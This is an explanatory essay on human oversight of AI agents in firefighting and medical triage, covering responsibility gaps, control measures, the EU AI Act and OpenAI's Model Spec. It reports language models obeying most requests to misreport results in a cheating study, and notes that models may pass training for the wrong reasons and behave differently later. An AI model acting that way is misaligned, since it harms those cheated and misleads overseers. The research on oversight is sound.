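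People usually blame someone for an outcome only if that person could have foreseen it and done something about it. Whether a supervisor meets these conditions depends on why they didn't step in. In 2024 Verhagen and colleagues discussed missed interventions with a focus group of five experts, two from computer science and one each from engineering, law and human factors. All five thought that a missed intervention caused by overload indicates a lack of meaningful human control. One said that the operator's capacity is then lower than their responsibility. They also agreed that it matters why an operator fails to notice a sensitive decision. One expert said that an operator who could do nothing about it should not be held responsible, and that it is then unclear whether a designer is responsible or nobody is.

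### Whether anyone is responsible

The argument that nobody may be responsible goes back to the philosopher Andreas Matthias. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) summarises his reasoning. When a machine fails, people normally trace the failure to its designers, owners or controllers, because they determine how it operates. But a machine that learns from experience may do things that none of them specified, so tracing the failure to them no longer seems right. Matthias concluded that people must either accept some harms for which nobody can be held responsible, or give up such machines and their benefits.

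This argument does not fit the firefighting agents well, because they follow fixed rules. Anyone who reads the equations can work out before a fire which decisions an agent with a threshold of 5.0 will keep. If one of those decisions goes wrong, the officer who approved the threshold can hardly call it unforeseeable. The argument applies better to a team that uses a language model, since even the model's developers may be unable to predict how it will respond to a new situation.

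A team can also lose one kind of responsibility and keep others. Danaher describes a European Commission report on autonomous vehicles that distinguishes five gaps in responsibility. After a harm, there may be nobody to explain it publicly, nobody to blame, or nobody to pay compensation. Before a harm, there may be nobody with a duty to prevent it, or nobody cultivating a readiness to take responsibility for what the machine does. A fire brigade can close the compensation gap with insurance. A missing duty to prevent harm is easier to overlook, because the supervisor may assume that the engineers checked the threshold while the engineers assume that the supervisor will catch any errors it causes.

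Daniel Tigard, another philosopher whom Danaher discusses, denies that there is a gap. He argues that if responsibility traces back to a person, that person can answer for the harm, and that otherwise nobody is a fitting target for blame and it is a mistake to demand one. The second claim probably won't satisfy the injured firefighter, who may ask why the brigade used a system that nobody would have to answer for. But that complaint is about people's decision to use the agent.

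### Blaming the supervisor

Even when someone is responsible for a harm, the blame may fall on the wrong person. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. As Danaher summarises her argument, people may unfairly blame the users of automated driving systems for harm while the owners and controllers escape blame, although users typically have no say in how the technology is designed or run.

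This mistake is easy to make with dynamic allocation. The agent announces each allocation, so a log would show that the supervisor received a message, could have taken the decision back and did nothing, which looks like consent. The log might not show that the threshold was too high, or that the supervisor was reading something else at the time.

One way to judge whether the blame is fair is to look at what other people do in the same position. In the firefighting experiment, participants took back only about 27% of the sensitive decisions that the more autonomous agent kept. If most people leave such decisions alone, one more missed intervention is weak evidence of negligence and better evidence that the threshold or the workload was wrong. But a brigade can reasonably expect more of a trained officer than of volunteers. A supervisor who read the message, saw the danger and still left the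 decision to the agent has little excuse.

### The case for leaving some gaps open

Danaher argues that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap for tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and any decision leaves a moral stain. For example, a physician with two dying patients, aged 80 and 50, may have the time and resources to save only one. The physician can pretend that the choice isn't tragic, accept responsibility and live with it, or pass the choice to someone else. Passing it on moves the distress to another person, as when social media companies employ moderators to look at traumatic material all day. A machine can make the choice without suffering, but this relieves people of the distress only if they accept that nobody is responsible for the machine's choice.

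Dynamic allocation gives the most painful choices to one person. In triage, the agent handles the routine patients and leaves the doctor to decide between the two who need the same bed. Participants in the later triage experiment reported a lower moral load when the agent decided everything, which is some evidence that concentrating the hard choices on the doctor matters.

Danaher limits his argument to tragic choices and to machines that people have good reason to think reliable. He also acknowledges that people who delegate too often may lose their moral skills. One objection is that a lottery could spare people the choice just as well. He accepts this for evenly balanced cases, but thinks that other cases, such as dividing money among hospitals, call for weighing many considerations.

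Ezio Di Nucci objects more fundamentally that people who delegate a choice keep all their responsibility for it. If hospital managers would be responsible for dividing a budget badly themselves, it is hard to see why letting a machine divide it should excuse them. Danaher replies that the decision to delegate is separate from the choice itself and can be blameless even if the choice turns out badly, as when two parties take a dispute to an arbitrator. He adds that if a choice is truly tragic, perhaps nobody should have to bear responsibility for the outcome, even without a machine. This second reply seems to weaken his case for machines. If a doctor who chooses between two equal patients deserves no blame, a hospital could stop blaming its doctors instead of using a machine, though they would still suffer the distress of choosing.

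Danaher's argument also doesn't excuse anyone for the firefighter's burns. The agent sent a crew into excessive heat while every big fire was still burning. It could have put out a big fire first, so this was not a tragic choice between equal claims. The danger is that an organisation will describe an ordinary mistake as a tragic choice. Rubel and colleagues, whom Danaher cites, call a related practice "agency laundering", in which someone obscures their own responsibility by handing decisions to a machine.

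### Whether people delegate to avoid responsibility

Experiments suggest that people behave worse when a machine acts for them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had people observe ten die rolls in private and report the results. Participants earned one cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2 and so on, so they could earn more by lying. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or used one of three methods to instruct a machine to report them.

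| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | About 95% |
| Told the machine which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study, 801 people did the same task, but those offered a machine could choose whether to use it. About half did, and their honesty was much the same as in the first study. Köbis and colleagues conclude that vague instructions make cheating easier because people don't have to ask for it explicitly.

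Like the dial, an allocation threshold lets people permit something without stating it. An officer who might hesitate to write "the agent may send a crew into excessive heat without asking" could permit the same thing by setting the threshold to 5.0. The study didn't test thresholds, and an officer has no cash incentive to choose a high one. Still, its findings give brigades a reason to show whoever approves a threshold which decisions the agent would make without asking.

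Köbis and colleagues also had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for human and machine agents. They found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more. In a tax version of the task, where the money went to the Red Cross, people wanted machine agents to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents 85.0%, a small but significant difference.

The agents themselves differed much more. Human agents obeyed about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, although refusing cost them money. Four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, obeyed about 95% of such requests in the die-roll task and about 60% in the tax task. Newer models have replaced these, so the percentages may no longer hold. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the user's instructions reduced cheating the most. Likewise, in a fire brigade, an artificial agent may carry out a bad instruction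 that a human subordinate might refuse.

Tontrup and Sprigman, in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, studied responsibility more directly. Participants divided $10 between themselves and another person, and could involve ChatGPT in the decision. If they did, ChatGPT also carried out the transfer by sending the recipient a payment code. Around 35% involved ChatGPT, even though it made the experiment take much longer, and they gave the other person significantly less. Participants who attributed more responsibility to the AI were more likely to use it. The researchers also ran a control condition in which an ordinary computer program followed the same steps, to isolate the effect of the AI's perceived responsibility.

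People chose whether to involve ChatGPT, so those who did may have differed from the others to begin with. Prosocial people, who would normally give more, were more likely to involve it, which makes it harder to attribute the lower transfers to selfish people choosing the AI. This also suggests that delegation appeals most to people who would otherwise feel guilty.

Keeping formal control may not prevent such effects. RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* describes experiments by Terrucha and Köbis in which people fully determined what their agents would do, for example by writing the rules or setting the goals, but delegating still appeared to change their choices.

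All of these participants chose to delegate or were told to, and most could gain money by behaving badly. A fire supervisor earns nothing by leaving a decision with the agent. But the agent makes the allocation, so a supervisor who wants to avoid responsibility for a painful choice can wait instead of delegating.

### Three components of control

If supervisors are to answer for a team's decisions, someone should check that they really had control. Van den Bosch and colleagues propose measuring three components, which they tried out in their triage experiment:

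- Subjective control is the person's experience of being in control. Participants answered questions about it and said how content they were with four of the decisions, chosen at random.
- Normative control is the ability to make the team follow guidelines set by an outside authority. The researchers calculated the share of decisions that a medical expert had judged acceptable.
- Moral control is the ability to make the team act on the person's own moral values. The researchers compared each decision with the priorities the person had stated.

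The researchers conclude that their measures were sensitive enough to detect differences between the ways of dividing the work. But only one of the three components, normative control, differed significantly. On a scale from −1 to 1, moral control ranged from −0.22 when person and agent divided the patients to 0.12 when the agent gave advice, and the overall average was indistinguishable from zero. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that the moral component measures control.

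People can feel in control when they are not, which is a problem for measures of subjective control. Participants' ratings did not differ significantly when the agent decided everything, although by then they could no longer influence its decisions. Perhaps stating their values beforehand was enough to make them feel in control, or perhaps 21 people were too few to reveal a difference. Van den Bosch and colleagues also doubt one of their own questions, which asked whether the participant's decisions had resulted in a good distribution of care. Someone with no control could agree because the agent had distributed care well.

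Normative control has a different problem, because a team can follow guidelines by luck. If an expert accepts only one of the three destinations for each patient, a team that chose at random would still comply a third of the time, or two thirds of the time if the expert accepts two. The researchers therefore call compliance a weak measure, though they think sustained compliance is usually a sign of control. The experts in the 2024 focus group similarly thought that a single good outcome may be accidental and a bad one may be a mistake by someone who was fully in control, but that outcomes from many situations give a better picture.

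A stronger test would be to change a guideline before the next round and tell only the doctors. This would directly test the tracking that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require. Suppose two teams each comply with the guidelines for 12 of 16 patients, one because the doctor corrects the agent and the other because the agent's defaults happen to match the guidelines. Only the first team's decisions should follow the change.

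Compliance scores can also underestimate control, since a doctor who knowingly breaks a guideline to save a bed for a sicker patient may lose points despite being in control.

### The lowest of five scores

In the firefighting experiment, Verhagen and colleagues scored each participant on five aspects of control, converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1 and took the lowest:

control = min(a, b, c, d, e)

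This method is adapted from the "cascade approach", which other researchers developed for automated driving. The cascade approach rates control by its weakest part, so a driver who understands the car perfectly but isn't paying attention gets a low score. The following table gives a worked example for an invented supervisor.

| Component | How the researchers measured it | Invented result | Score |
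|---|---|---|---|
| a. Exertion of operational control | Seven questions on matters such as time pressure, answered from 1 to 5 | Average of 4 | (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75 |
| b. Involvement | Quiz about the situation | 7 of 8 correct | 0.88 |
| c. Understanding of the agent | Quiz about the agent's behaviour | 4 of 8 correct | 0.50 |
| d. Interaction with the agent | Share of decisions handled correctly | 10 of 13 | 0.77 |
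| e. Understanding of moral responsibility | Two questions, answered from 1 to 7 | Average of 6 | (6 − 1)/6 = 0.83 |

This supervisor's control is 0.50, although the average of the five scores is about 0.75. Handling all 13 decisions correctly would not change the result. Answering seven of the eight questions about the agent correctly would raise control to 0.75, and operational control would then be the lowest score.

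In the experiment, the average was 46.90% with the more autonomous agent and 50.58% with the less autonomous one, a small but statistically significant difference. The most common weakness was that people didn't know enough about what the agent was doing and why. Understanding of the agent was the lowest component in 39.46% of cases, followed by involvement and operational control (19.05% each), understanding of responsibility (12.24%) and interaction (10.20%).

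Weaknesses in human control also differed between the two agents. Operational control was the lowest component in 26.03% of cases with the less autonomous agent and 12.16% with the more autonomous one, probably because people had to make more decisions with the less autonomous agent, which left them less time and overview. Interaction was the lowest in 1.37% of cases with the less autonomous agent and 18.92% with the more autonomous one.

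The difference in interaction results partly from how interaction was measured. The less autonomous agent never kept a decision that the researchers thought a person should take back, so a supervisor who did nothing would have scored a perfect 1.00. With the more autonomous agent, the same supervisor would have scored lower, but perhaps not by much. Someone who never intervened could get the invented supervisor's score of 10 out of 13, if the other three were sensitive decisions that the agent kept.

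In 2024 the researchers planned to use the hit rate for this component, which would have given that supervisor a score of 0. But no hits were possible with the less autonomous agent, which may be why they changed the measure. The new measure also penalises unnecessary interventions, which two of the five experts had considered unimportant for control.

Using the lowest component as the final score can hide improvements in the others. When the agents explained potential consequences, interaction was the lowest component in only 4.00% of cases, compared with 10.42% when they explained feature contributions and 16.33% when they gave no additional information. But operational control was the lowest more often, and the final scores did not differ significantly between explanations. These percentages are based on few cases, with 4.00% representing about two.

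The minimum also tends to be too low when the components contain random error. Suppose a supervisor has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly in both eight-question quizzes. The lower of the two scores will average about 61%, because bad luck in either quiz lowers it. The true level of control in the experiment may therefore have been higher than 47% or 51%, although this error should affect both agents about equally.

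A score of 0.50 on a quiz also may not represent the same amount of control as a 0.50 on a questionnaire. Easier quiz questions about the agent would have made understanding the weakest component less often. The responsibility score averages how responsible people held themselves and how responsible they held the agent. Unless the second answer is reverse-scored, someone who blames the agent for everything gets a higher score.

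Still, this measure guards against false confidence better than a questionnaire alone. A supervisor who feels fully in control but can't say what the agent is doing will get a low score. A good outcome doesn't raise the score by itself, so luck is also less of a problem. But an anxious supervisor who is doing everything right may score low too.

Most of the experts in the focus group valued the cascade approach as a first step but wanted to see the separate scores as well as the final one. Verhagen and colleagues illustrate why with two invented operators. The overloaded operator has a final score of 0 and the inexperienced one has 2, but the overloaded operator may be easier to help because only one aspect needs to improve instead of three. The experts also rejected a pass mark because the scores are partly subjective and control is a matter of degree, so by their reasoning 46.90% is neither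 a pass nor a fail.

Neither measure shows who should be held responsible for a bad decision, because both cover only the person working with the agent. One of the experts pointed out that a designer can also make human control meaningful through how the robot works. A low score may show that a supervisor could not fairly be held responsible for the agent's decision, which is a reason to look next at the people who approved the threshold and organised the work.

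### Article 14 of the AI Act

European law approaches control through what the human overseer is able to do. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

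- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for problems;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop it safely.

The Act also requires the organisation using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This makes it harder for a hospital or fire brigade to leave oversight to an untrained or unsupported supervisor.

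An override button would help a provider meet the fourth requirement, but the firefighting experiment suggests that people may seldom use one when it matters. The quiz results are relevant to the first requirement, because participants often understood the agent less well than anything else the researchers measured. Article 14 sets no minimum hit rate or control score, so a regulator would have to judge in each case whether oversight is effective.

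The Act lists emergency patient triage among its high-risk uses, so Article 14 would probably cover a real version of the triage agent. The duties for such uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products that EU safety law already covers.

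## Limits on the agent's authority and other safeguards

An override lets a supervisor correct the agent after it has kept a decision. People can also limit beforehand which decisions the agent may keep. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose doing this with a moral operational design domain, a stated range of situations and norms outside which the agent may not decide.

The idea comes from automated driving. Engineers specify the conditions in which a car may drive itself, such as the type of road, the weather and the other traffic, and a human driver is responsible outside those conditions. These specifications mostly concern what the car can do safely. The moral version adds what the system ought to do, given the values and norms of the people it affects. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hammer, which a person can use as a weapon but ought to use on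 nails. Similarly, a robot may be able to send a crew an order even if the fire brigade thinks it ought not to.

A domain can include material conditions, relational ones (how people and machines interact) and moral ones. A fire brigade might write something like this for its robot:

| Kind of condition | The robot may decide alone only if |
|---|---|
| Material | the temperature is not above the safety limit |
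| Relational | the supervisor has answered a message within the last two minutes |
| Moral | no option sends a person into the building or abandons a known victim |

An allocation threshold depends on a single number, so one low score can leave a grave decision with the agent. Under these conditions, the decision about the critically injured victim would go to the supervisor whatever its score, because one of the options sends a crew in. The brigade can also prepare for surprises by listing the decisions the robot may make instead of those it may not. For example, none of the four sensitivity equations applies to a victim who refuses to leave, but if the robot notices the refusal, it has to pass the decision on because that decision isn't on the permitted list.

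To define such a domain, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues suggest modelling the environment and then using interviews, workshops and past cases to find out which moral reasons matter to whom. These reasons may conflict. In their example of automated hiring, an employer may want to attract more applicants and reduce discrimination, while applicants want control over how they present themselves.

The agent must then stay inside the domain. Engineers know how to enforce some physical limits. A geofence keeps a drone out of an area, and flight envelope protection stops a pilot's commands from taking an aircraft beyond its safe limits. Moral limits are harder to enforce because, for example, no set of coordinates marks where an invasion of privacy begins. Designers could aim for statistical guarantees about outcomes, but Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn that these might not hold in real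 use. They expect the boundaries to stay blurred, since people disagree about morality and much of it is hard to measure. They therefore want people to decide when the system should depart from its domain, and whether to use an agent at all.

A brigade can sometimes replace a vague moral limit with a precise physical one, for instance by giving the robot no means of sending orders to a crew. This would reliably stop the robot from sending anyone into excessive heat, but the robot could still search one room after another while the time for a rescue ran out.

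Van Diggelen and colleagues set the strictest limit. In their military teams, people make all the moral decisions, and machines may only carry them out. They define a moral decision as one that affects human values, including a decision to do nothing or to delegate to another decision-maker. Taken literally, this would rule out dynamic allocation, because an agent that keeps or passes on a decision is deciding whether to delegate it. They probably don't intend this, since in one of their patterns a drone detects a sensitive situation and leaves the decision to a person. Approving the threshold in advance could also count as a human decision, at least if officers can predict from it which decisions the agent will keep.

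### Three further properties

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues require three other properties besides the domain:

- People and agents have compatible representations of the task, their roles and each other's limits.
- People have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility.
- Explicit links connect the agent's actions to decisions by people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

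Incompatible representations can be dangerous even if every component works. If a driver believes the car is in control while its software treats the driver as in control, nobody is driving. In a milder case, nearly half of the participants in the firefighting experiment did not notice that one agent was making far more of the decisions than the other, so they could hardly have adjusted their supervision to account for it.

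The requirement about ability and authority takes the form of an ordering, which comes from work by Flemisch and colleagues:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

People should have authority only over what they are able to control, and responsibility only for what they have authority over. A supervisor who has an override button but receives more messages than anyone could read has the authority to take decisions back but not the ability. Unless the brigade sends fewer messages or adds a second supervisor, it should hold the supervisor responsible for less. Ability can also decline over time, as when a manager approves an AI system's hiring recommendations without really assessing the candidates.

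Actions and decisions must be traceable to each other in both directions. When approving a threshold, an officer should understand which decisions it leaves to the agent. After an injury, an investigator should be able to trace the order that sent the crew in back to the threshold, the officer who approved it and the officer's reasons. This requires logging design and policy decisions as well as the agent's actions. Even a complete log may not settle who is responsible, because many people and several interacting machines may have contributed to the result.

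Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues regard all four properties as necessary but not sufficient for meaningful human control, and each as a matter of degree. They do not know how much of each is enough. They proposed the properties after discussions across disciplines and illustrated them with automated cars and hiring, but they offer no experimental evidence for them.

### Safety margins and fixed lists

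An agent may keep a grave decision because it has underestimated the moral sensitivity. One safeguard is to lower the threshold when the score is uncertain. The agent would pass a decision on if

M + kσ > θ

where M is the moral sensitivity score, σ is the standard error of that score, θ is the allocation threshold and k sets the caution. If errors follow a normal distribution, k = 1.64 means passing on every decision that has more than a 5% chance of really being above the threshold.

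Suppose the threshold is 5.0 and a decision scores 4.5. With a standard error of 0.2, the score plus the margin is 4.83, and the agent keeps the decision. With a standard error of 0.5, the sum is 5.32, and the agent passes it on. The margin helps only if the uncertainty differs between decisions. If every score had a standard error of 0.5, the rule would have the same effect as lowering the threshold to 4.18 for every decision.

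The extra messages take up the supervisor's attention, and the margin covers only the uncertainty the agent can estimate. A standard error calculated from the rescue equation could be small even when the score is badly wrong because the equation omits a feature.

Verhagen and colleagues tested a lower threshold for all decisions, which slightly raised moral trust and the control score. They did not test a threshold that varied with uncertainty.

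A fixed list of decisions that the agent must always pass to the supervisor protects against a score that is wrong for a whole class of cases. For example, the agent with the 5.0 threshold never passes a rescue decision to the supervisor when the temperature is below the safety limit. Requiring the supervisor to make every decision to send in a crew would prevent this. It would also exempt these decisions from the cost rule, so the agent could not keep them because of estimated delay or workload.

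The rule works best if it names specific actions. Software can easily detect an order to a crew, but a rule reserving "decisions that affect human dignity" would bring back the problem of recognising such decisions. How much of the supervisor's time the rule takes up depends on how often the listed actions arise. In the simulated fire, the decision about locating the fire source arises only once, while rescue decisions arise whenever the robot finds a critically injured victim. Two victims found in quick succession would still have to wait for the same supervisor.

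The triage agents had a short list of this sort, since they always referred certain close cases to the doctor. The experiments did not isolate the effect of that rule, because the agents being compared also differed in other ways.

### When nobody answers

An agent that refers a decision to its supervisor and gets no reply needs a default. Without one, it might wait indefinitely or improvise a choice that nobody authorised. The agent should be able to follow the default without further moral judgement, and the supervisor should know what the default is before the work begins.

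Messages may go unanswered most often in the worst situations. Van Diggelen and colleagues give three reasons why armies want autonomous machines: radio contact may fail, events may move too fast for people, and there may be too many machines to control individually. Each of these makes an unanswered request more likely. A brigade that tests its default on a quiet training ground may therefore learn little about how often the robot will use it in a thick-walled building.

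There may also be no option that is safe for everyone. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe American soldiers in Afghanistan under fire from the roof of an apartment building that may have families inside. The soldiers can destroy the building, approach it and aim at the fighters, or withdraw. Withdrawing is the gentlest choice for any civilians inside, but it leaves the building and its surroundings to the enemy. A machine that always withdrew when it lost contact would do so even when its commander would have chosen another option.

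A good default is therefore one that people can reverse soon afterwards, such as continuing to fight the fire. But waiting may cause the victim irreversible harm, so reversibility rules out some defaults but doesn't determine which to choose. Scerri and colleagues ran agents with timed plans of this kind in an office, where mistakes are much easier to correct.

### Auditing retained decisions

If the agent keeps a sensitive decision and the supervisor doesn't notice, there may be no complaint or accident to reveal the missed intervention. A brigade can look for such cases by reviewing a random sample of the decisions the agent kept.

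Suppose the agent keeps 1,000 decisions over a year. Reviewers draw 100 at random and judge whether the agent should have kept each one and whether its choice was sound.

| | Sound decision | Wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| Agent was right to keep it | 90 | 4 |
| Supervisor should have made it | 5 | 1 |

Six of the 100 are missed interventions, which suggests about 60 in the year. With a sample this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 12.5%, or roughly 30 to 125 decisions.

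The two questions also lead to different fixes. The agent made five wrong decisions, but it was right to make four of them itself. A lower threshold might have sent the fifth to the supervisor. Preventing errors like the other four requires changing how the agent makes routine choices.

An audit also supplies a number that a log of overrides cannot. Suppose the log shows that supervisors took back 22 sensitive decisions during the year. That might look like active supervision. But with an estimated 60 missed interventions, the hit rate is

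22 / (22 + 60) = 27%

which is about the rate that Verhagen and colleagues found with their more autonomous agent. If the true number of misses were 30, the hit rate would be 42%, and if it were 125, it would be 15%. The brigade would know that supervisors missed more than half of the sensitive decisions, but it would need a larger sample to say much more.

Random samples often miss rare disasters. If five of the 1,000 decisions were disastrous, a sample of 100 would have a 59% chance of containing none of them. Reviewers would need to examine about 450 decisions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. It makes sense to review every decision that preceded an injury and keep the random sample for decisions that attracted no attention.

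Reviewers should also judge each case before they see its score or outcome. Otherwise, they may assume that a decision with a low score was routine, or that a reckless choice was wise because the victim was rescued. If two reviewers each spend ten minutes on a case, 100 cases take about 33 hours of work. The results come too late to help anyone harmed by the sampled decisions, but they can be used to improve the threshold for the next fire.

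The firefighting and triage experiments did not test audits. The researchers could score every decision because they had set the standard beforehand and software recorded each decision. A real brigade would have to reconstruct what the robot and the supervisor knew at the time, which is another reason to keep the logs that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recommend.

### Asking about values again

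An agent can follow a model of its users' values that is outdated or was never accurate. Eliciting their values again lets users correct this, but a different answer doesn't always mean that someone's values have changed.

In the kidney allocation research by Boerstler and colleagues, people departed from their usual answer to controversial cases 12 to 14% of the time. Take a doctor who does so 13% of the time, independently on each occasion, and whose underlying view stays the same. The chance that two sessions produce different answers to the same question is

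2 × 0.13 × 0.87 = 23%

An agent that always adopted the latest answer would often change its behaviour for no good reason. If it asked three times and used the majority answer, the chance of adopting the unusual answer would fall from 13% to about 5%. Several sessions close together help to establish what a doctor thinks now, despite random variation in the answers, and a session some months later can reveal whether the doctor has changed their mind.

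Repeating the triage questionnaire would take more of the doctor's time and would not fix badly worded questions. The agent still would not learn whether a preference for younger patients should ever outweigh severe illness. It would help more to show the doctor some cases that the agent decided using the stated values and ask whether the results were acceptable.

A team could also elicit people's values again when there are signs of trouble, such as repeated overrides of the same kind. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues mention methods that detect when the relation between a system's inputs and what it predicts has changed, which might provide another signal. In the triage experiments, people stated their values once per session with the agents, so the results give no evidence on how often to ask.

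### Training supervisors

Participants in the firefighting experiment often scored lowest on understanding the agent, which training could address. Supervisors could learn which features the score leaves out, and practise catching mistakes by working with an agent that sometimes keeps a decision it should pass to a human.

Verhagen and colleagues believe that more training and experience could make supervising the less autonomous agent less demanding. They expect the same for people who see explanations of potential consequences, the only kind of explanation that increased overrides in their experiment. They doubt that training would improve supervisors' interventions if the agent showed only feature contributions or no additional information. They did not test any of this, since all participants completed a tutorial and the experiment did not compare different amounts of training.

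Experience in other fields suggests that training may have only modest effects. Van Diggelen and colleagues point out that soldiers learn the ethics of war in basic training, yet even the most experienced find some dilemmas in modern conflicts difficult. The physicians who were misled by errors planted in ChatGPT's output had also been trained in AI literacy. A brigade should therefore check what its training achieves. If supervisors take back more decisions after training, routine ones as well as sensitive ones, they may only have become more willing to step in.

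Verhagen and colleagues also suggest studying the reverse arrangement, in which a person does the work and the agent oversees it. The person acting would then also be responsible, which could remove much of the doubt about who made a decision. But the difficulty would return whenever the agent intervened, because an intervention that broke the guidelines could leave nobody responsible for the harm.

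### Written rules for general-purpose agents

General-purpose AI agents now raise similar questions in everyday tasks, such as booking a trip or repairing a program. The developer cannot list every decision beforehand, and a user who had to approve each step would gain little from the assistant. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company's models should behave, addresses this with an agreed "scope of autonomy". It defines which smaller goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when the assistant must stop for clarification or approval.

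A product's settings can establish the scope. For instance, a user who has switched on automatic code changes has agreed to let the assistant edit the program directly. The assistant can also agree on a scope with the user. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the assistant to book a business trip to London. Before booking anything, it proposes a budget of $4,000, a hotel near Canary Wharf and a 24-hour limit for completing the reservations, then asks whether this is right.

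The rules for asking, refusing and proceeding in the version of October 27, 2025 include the following:

| Situation | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| The action is within the agreed scope and the user's intention is clear | Proceed, keeping side effects small and reversible where possible |
| The user may have made a mistake, or the source of an instruction is doubtful | Lean towards asking before any potentially costly action |
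| The task needs a wider scope, or would go much better with one | Tell the user and seek approval |
| The scope's time limit has passed | Stop until someone confirms a new scope |
| An instruction conflicts with a "root" rule, which no user or developer can override | Decline that part of the request |
| Two root rules conflict | Default to inaction |

The assistant needs explicit authorisation for some activities, such as acquiring resources or starting other agents. Any agents it delegates work to must keep to the same scope and obey the same orders to stop. The assistant may not leave that scope even if doing so seems to be in the user's interest.

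The scope resembles a moral operational design domain that a user and an assistant draw up for one task, while the root rules resemble a fixed list. The main difference from dynamic allocation is that moral sensitivity alone does not trigger a handover. For example, OpenAI wants the assistant to write a business plan for a tobacco company without first asking the user to justify it, though many people would consider this a morally serious matter. Yet when a user asks it to delete old promotional emails, the assistant should suggest archiving them instead, because deletion is hard to undo. It pauses over the less serious request because the rules depend largely on authority, reversibility and the user's intentions.

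This has the advantage that the assistant doesn't impose its own moral views. OpenAI also bars it from acting as an enforcer of law or morality, and from contacting a user's colleague on its own initiative to settle a quarrel. The simulated rescue agents that change their task list on moral grounds would break these rules unless someone had authorised the changes. The disadvantage is that the user who approves a scope may not bear the consequences. OpenAI tells the assistant to limit disruption to non-users, but a firefighter or a patient deserves more say than this gives them.

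Defaulting to inaction is also easier for an office assistant than for a rescue robot. The root rules are mostly prohibitions, and when two of them conflict, an assistant can usually avoid breaking either by doing nothing. A rescue robot may also have a duty to act, which it would break by doing nothing.

OpenAI recognises that asking people for confirmation more often can make them less careful. If an agent must ask before every trivial action, users could learn to approve everything automatically. The same could happen to a fire supervisor, so a brigade that adds safety margins and reserves more decisions for humans should check whether people still read the agent's messages. A rising approval rate may mean that the agent's proposals have improved or that people have stopped examining them.

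OpenAI has since revised the *Model Spec*, so the current wording may differ. Its *Model Release Notes* describe an August 18, 2026 update that covers teenagers, unsupported premises, clarity about a model's capabilities, and some small changes. They do not mention a change to the scope of autonomy.

A written rule also differs from a geofence in that training may not make a model follow it in every situation. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's production models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. Training may lag behind new rules, accidentally teach the wrong behaviour or fail to cover unusual cases. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. OpenAI has released test scenarios covering many of the rules. It reports broad improvement over time, though it attributes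 a small part of this to judging older models by newer rules.

Software outside the model can enforce part of a scope. OpenAI recommends recording scopes in a structured form, with fields for the permitted tools, the latest time and the maximum cost, so that the platform can check and enforce them. A payment system can then refuse to spend more than $4,000 on the London trip, whatever the model attempts. It cannot enforce the instruction to avoid bad surprises in the same way, because a hotel can cost less than the limit and still be one the user would never have chosen.
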